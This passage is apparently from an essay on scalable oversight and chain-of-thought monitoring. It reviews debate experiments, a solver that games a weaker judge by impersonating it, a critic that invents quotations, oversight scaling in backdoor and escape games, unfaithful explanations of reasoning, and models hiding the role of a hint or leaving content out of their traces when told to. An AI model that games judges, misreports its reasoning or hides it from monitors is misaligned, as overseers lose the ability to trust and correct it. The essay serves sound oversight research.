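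On harder questions, a judge may only be guessing. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a weaker model had to decide between two strong models that disagreed about expert-level questions. After an ordinary debate, the judge was right 49.2 percent of the time. When the researchers told the strong models to look for the exact point they disagreed on and let them change their answers, the judge's accuracy rose to 62.1 percent. Part of this gain presumably came from the strong models settling the question themselves, since a judge will nearly always accept an answer they agree on. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest, but two dishonest models could agree on a false answer.

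### Training against a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) measured how far a model learns to exploit a weaker judge when training rewards it for the judge's approval. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

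Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell, even as the judge's approval kept rising. The model had learned to add comments impersonating the judge or a critic to its solutions. By 30 percent of the way through training, it did this about 90 percent of the time.

With a critic that earned a reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, accuracy reached 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap, (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6). The stability matters more than the extra two points because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so doesn't know when to stop training.

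The critic learned in training to attack correct solutions, even though its instructions were to confirm them. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers imposed a 150-word limit. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made this weaker judge more accurate, so rebuttals may be useful in training even though they did not improve single verdicts in the study by Elasky and colleagues.

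Kenton and colleagues also tried having the solver write short numbered steps, with no critic. Accuracy peaked lower and fell faster than with ordinary solutions, even though the steps should have made solutions easier to check. They suggest that the format took effort away from the mathematics.

They compare their results with a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, who trained a smaller model on easier problems and limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). In both experiments, the solver got better at mathematics while the critic got better at misleading the judge. The critic in the Wells experiment did this by raising spurious objections.

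### How far behind an overseer can be

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If an overseer has rating G and the system it oversees has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The overseer has a 50 percent chance of success when the ratings are equal and a 1 in 11 chance when its rating is 400 points lower, as for the chess player with the lying advisers. The researchers took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. A 400-point gap in general ratings therefore means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

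The stronger model might deceive the weaker one more or less often than that, because general ability may help one role more than the other. So the researchers also rated each model as overseer and as opponent in four games. The overseer judges a debate in one game, and in the others it has to identify a hidden killer, find a backdoor in a program, or stop a fictional AI system from escaping.

They used these ratings to estimate the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the risk of failure compounds across steps, as it does in a long argument. With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 rating points, the estimated success rates were 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for the hidden killer, 10.0 percent for backdoors and 9.4 percent for the escape.

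Debate leads mostly because its judge is more likely to win by guessing. A judge who guesses wins half of all debates but almost never wins the other games. At this gap, oversight by debate did only 1.7 percentage points better than guessing.

The trends in these ratings as models become more capable are more encouraging. On the main set of debate questions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. In the backdoor experiments, attackers' ratings rose faster with general ability than overseers' ratings did, but mainly because more of the attackers' backdoors worked. The working backdoors were no harder to detect. These trends are straight-line fits to models from early 2025 or before, so they are weak evidence about capability gaps much larger than the ones tested.

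### Inferences nobody has put to a judge

Researchers could score all these judges only because they already knew the answers. The tasks cover deduction in code and mathematics, induction from a few examples in the grid puzzles, abduction in the detective stories, and testimony about specialist facts. No weaker judge in these experiments had to assess a rule learned from a million pumps, an analogy with a conveniently chosen case, an estimate with missing corrections, or a score given without reasons. Recchia and colleagues' prediction that debaters will abandon hunches they can't defend also remains untested.

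Most of the ability gaps between the judges and the models they judged were small. Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6, its immediate successor, and the judges of code could solve at least half the problems themselves. Someone overseeing a system far more capable than any person might make different kinds of mistakes.

In the detective and specialist experiments, the researchers also assigned each debater a side. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that this measures how well judges do on average, not in the worst case. A selective reasoner could search thousands of false claims for the easiest one to defend. The training experiments come closest to this situation, since the solver chose its own answers and learned which ones the judge would accept.

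Heuristic estimates would be fairly easy to test. Two debaters could argue about how many twin primes there are below one million, one for a high figure and the other for a low one, before a judge who knows none of the corrections. The true count is known, so researchers could measure how far each debater moved the judge by leaving out corrections.

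## Whether the written reasoning is the reasoning used

The judges in these experiments had to decide whether an answer was right, not whether the debater had reached it by the written argument. A deduction's validity doesn't depend on how the debater reached the answer, so Lean's kernel can check a proof regardless of where it came from.

With other kinds of inference, the strength of an argument depends partly on how the system arrived at it. An AI system might warn that the hospital's pump may crack because a very similar pump cracked elsewhere. That similarity is much weaker evidence if the system searched for a match to support a conclusion it had already reached.

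The origin of a recommendation matters even more when the overseer wants to know the system's aims. A system might recommend a new pump because the old bearing is worn, or because its training rewarded it for recommending new pumps. It could give the same sound argument about the bearing in both cases. The most convenient evidence of what led to the recommendation is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards its answer.

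### How a model added 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found two routes running in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is a correct argument that anyone checking the sum could rely on, but it was a false account of what the model had done. The researchers suggested that the model had learned to explain addition from text written by people, but had to learn separately how to add. The model gave this explanation after its answer, so it wasn't a reasoning trace,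 but a trace can also misdescribe how a model reached its answer.

A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that actually produced the answer. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, define two other properties. Legibility is whether a person can read and follow the trace. Coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning that someone with the user's expertise would need to reach the same output. A trace can have any one of these properties and lack another, as three possible traces for the same sum show:

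| What the model writes, if it used the two parallel routes | Legible | Full coverage | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so 95" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "About 92, and ends in 5, so 95", written in code | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Ends in 5, so 95" | Yes | No | Yes, as far as it goes |

Monitorability is broader than any of these. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines it in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Monitorability therefore depends on who is monitoring the system and what they are looking for.

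Emmons and colleagues had a language model grade traces for legibility and coverage, each from 0 to 4. To test the grader, they damaged good traces. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language sharply lowered the legibility score. Deleting an important step lowered the coverage score but often left the remaining text as legible as before. They then graded traces from five 2025 reasoning models on hard questions that the models had answered correctly. Average scores ranged from 97% to 100% of the maximum for legibility and from 95% to 99% for coverage.

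These scores are reassuring about models of that time, but the schoolbook explanation of 36 + 59 would also get a perfect score. Emmons and colleagues did not measure faithfulness because nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the trace. They also did not test models that were trying to hide something.

### A monitor can fail where the trace is informative

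Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that we can learn little about either property from evidence for the other. In their first case study, DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with identifying a flaw. Suppressing it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random patterns changed the verdict in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the reasoning in the trace had something to do with the verdict.

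But a jury of three other models couldn't grade the analyses reliably, even though it had the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer. Its grades matched the human ones 42 percent of the time. Marking every analysis "correct" would have matched them 53 percent of the time. Across three models under test, the jury identified only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses.

In one of these analyses, the model wrongly claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory for it, and the jury unanimously agreed. The program reserves enough because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. The jury could read the whole argument but lacked the skill to find the error.

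The second case study had the opposite result. Li and colleagues added hints from a supposed authority to factual questions, and a monitor correctly picked out the cases in which the hint had changed the answer. But a rule that looked only at the final answers did equally well, so the trace may have contributed nothing. Seven kinds of analysis also failed to find a compact mechanism inside the model that explained its behaviour, so it remained unclear whether the traces were faithful.

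### Why some reasoning has to be on the page

A language model produces text one token at a time. To choose each token, it passes numbers through a fixed stack of layers, and everything within a layer happens at once. If each step of an argument needs the result of the previous step, the model has to do the steps in different layers, so the number of layers limits how many steps it can do before the next token. This limit is the model's serial depth. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can read it back and use the whole stack again for the next part.

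Suppose a model with 48 layers has to apply the Collatz rule (halve even numbers, triple odd ones and add one) 200 times, starting from a ten-digit number. Each step depends on whether the previous result was odd or even, and nobody knows a way to skip far ahead. Even if the model could do one step per layer, it would manage only 48 steps in one pass through its layers, so it would have to write down at least four intermediate numbers. Real models probably need several layers for each step, so they would have to write down more.

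Recognising a pattern can take a lot of computation but very few steps in sequence. To score a pump from forty sensor readings, for example, a network can multiply all forty by learned weights at the same time and add up the results. It can therefore produce the score without leaving any of this work in the trace, which it couldn't do with a long chain of deductions.

Li and colleagues recount a related distinction that Emmons and colleagues drew in 2025, between a trace that serves as computation and one that serves as rationalisation. In the Collatz problem, the model does part of its computation in the trace and couldn't finish if someone deleted the intermediate numbers. In the addition problem, the model already has its answer, so what it writes about carrying the 1 doesn't affect the result. An overseer can sometimes tell which case applies by changing a number in the trace and letting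 the model continue from there. If the answer changes accordingly, the model was using that number.

Emmons and his co-authors argued that monitorability matters more than faithfulness for catching misconduct as it happens. If a harmful plan is too complicated for a model to work out internally, the model has to write part of it down, where a monitor may see it. The trace can be useful for this even if it is an incomplete or inaccurate account of everything else happening inside the model.

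But a model only has to write down the reasoning it can't do internally. In an argument of 200 dependent steps, a model that can do 10 steps at a time has to write down about 20 results. A model that can do 50 at a time only has to write down four, and an overseer has to guess what happened in between. The longer trace might show that the system considered cavitation and rejected it for a bad reason. The shorter one might omit this entirely because it happened between two written results.

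### Longer problems without written steps

Models can complete increasingly long tasks without writing out their reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that the length of task models could complete this way, measured in human working time, had doubled roughly every year.

AISI's latest tests suggest a much bigger jump. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that the institute gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write out any working. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition mathematics student up to about 6 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. At one doubling a year, that increase would have taken about 2.7 years. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

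In May, AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026) set out how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Both time estimates measure how hard a problem is for people, not how many sequential steps it takes. A model may immediately find a trick that a student spends half an hour looking for. The ability is also patchy. A commenter on the LessWrong page about the study by Ward and colleagues points out that GPT-5.5, without written reasoning, can't reliably count down from a number below 100 while replacing each multiple of 7 with another word. So we shouldn't assume that a model can do every 40-minute task without writing out its reasoning. This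 patchiness makes it hard for an overseer to know which steps a particular trace should contain.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when they have lower perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some changes to a model's architecture also helped. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model's predictions are. A model that gives each actual next token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

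This finding is uncomfortable because lower perplexity is one of developers' main aims, so they can end up with a less transparent model without wanting one. OpenAI calls its measurements imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the same relationship and asks every leading developer to publish its own figures.

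### Models that reuse their layers

A looped architecture would raise serial depth directly, because it passes each token through the same layers several times instead of once. With L layers and T loops, the effective depth is L × T. Ouro-2.6B, a small looped model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and normally makes four loops, for an effective depth of 192. Eight loops would raise this to 384 without increasing the model's size.

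Press reports say GPT-6 Astra is a looped model, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested whether looping makes reasoning traces less informative. In five of their eight tasks, the question included a user's guess at the answer, and the guess was always right. A monitor judged whether the trace acknowledged the guess and relied on it.

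The score allows for the chance that a model might have found the answer without the guess. Suppose a model is right in one attempt out of four without the guess and in all four with it. At least 75 percent of its right answers with the guess must then be due to the guess. If the monitor finds that the guess is credited in only two of those four traces, the score is 50/75, or 67 percent. A score of 100 percent means that the guess was credited at least as often as this minimum.

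The researchers then told the models not to reveal the role of the guess. As they raised the number of loops from four to eight, the smaller Ouro model's score fell from 78 to 42 percent on logic questions, from 41 to 24 percent on science and from 54 to 44 percent on engineering. Its score stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks. The models mostly answered as accurately as before, so they weren't just breaking down at an unfamiliar depth.

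However, Wang and colleagues found no evidence that looped models are systematically less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth. The looped models available for this research are small, researchers can change the number of loops in only one suitable family, and the ordinary models were also trained differently from the looped ones. The results make it plausible that extra loops can hide reasoning on some tasks, but they don't establish whether looping explains the change in Astra. The change might be due to greater general ability instead.

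### How far models can control their traces

A model that can leave out steps it doesn't need might also be able to choose what to leave out. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks, each of which combined an ordinary question with an instruction about the trace, such as to write it all in lower case. The leading models complied between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the time. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* gives the example of reasoning about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions like that 5 percent of the time. Models often remarked in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it.

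Larger models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning, but all the models had less control the longer they reasoned. In one small model, reinforcement learning on mathematics, which rewards right answers, cut compliance by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI concluded that this kind of control was unlikely to be a major risk at the time. It also acknowledged that following a user's instruction about lower-case letters is only a stand-in for what a model would do if it had its own reason to hide something.

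Later evidence is less reassuring. OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' control over their traces. This seems to conflict with the March result on reinforcement learning, but that result came from a single small model trained on mathematics, and the effect probably depends on what the training rewards. AISI also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of a trace when told to. According to 凤凰网, the institute gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

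Length still seems to offer some protection. In AISI's tests, models had trouble keeping content out of traces that ran to tens of thousands of words. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026), even a model trained specifically to have more control complied less often in longer traces. But *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) warns that current tests of control have limitations, so low scores may create too much confidence. A model that scores low on a test may control its trace better under other conditions.

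### What a trace is still good for

For now, monitoring a model's trace can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a conference paper on the same research, found that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer traces were typically easier to monitor.

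*Monitoring Monitorability* found that when a weak model monitored a strong one, seeing the strong model's trace improved the weak model's performance and increased how much it gained from thinking for longer. The paper also found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, though it uses more computation overall. Asking the model follow-up questions and letting the monitor read the reasoning behind its replies also helped. We should be careful about taking such replies at face value, given the schoolbook account of 36 + 59, but they give a monitor more text in which to notice something wrong.

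Traces are better at exposing a problem than at ruling one out. If a system writes that it will exaggerate the wear on a bearing to get a new pump approved, the operator has good reason to investigate. A clean trace is harder to interpret. Suppose that 1 percent of a system's reports are deliberately misleading, that the trace reveals this 90 percent of the time, and that honest reports never look suspicious. After reading a clean trace, the operator can put the chance of being misled at about 0.1 percent. If the trace reveals it only half the time, the chance is 0.5 percent. The operator can't work out which figure to use from clean traces alone. Someone has to measure how often traces expose misconduct in known cases of it, and repeat this for each new model.

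Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out five conditions for this kind of monitoring to work:

1. The model produces a trace and needs it for complex reasoning.
2. People can read the trace.
3. The trace is faithful.
4. The monitor catches harmful behaviour.
5. Reading the trace adds something to watching the model's actions.

The third condition seems stricter than necessary if Emmons and his co-authors are right that a trace can expose a complicated plan without being faithful in every respect. The first condition is now most in doubt. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement that Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Google DeepMind describes monitorability as "more challenging" for Gemini 4 Argon than for its earlier models, though it still found the traces legible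 and informative.

Developers can also make traces less reliable by penalising a model during training for writing about cheating, because the model may learn to stop writing about it and carry on cheating. OpenAI has committed not to apply such pressure directly to the traces of its leading reasoning models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose signatories included researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and AISI, had already called this form of oversight promising but possibly fragile, and recommended using it alongside other methods. The online essay *Astra is hard to monitor* is more pessimistic, predicting that monitoring traces will probably never be easier than it is now and seeing no promising backup.

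Any of this is hard for outsiders to check. Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish and found that no developer reports on all five conditions, although at least one has reported on each condition. Most of the figures come from private tests on raw traces. Companies have a commercial reason to withhold these traces, since competitors could train their own models on them.

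A customer may see only a summary of the trace. Li and colleagues warn that summarising can remove the hedging and backtracking a monitor would need, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The water operator might read that the shaft is misaligned, when the raw trace went back and forth between misalignment and cavitation for several pages before settling.
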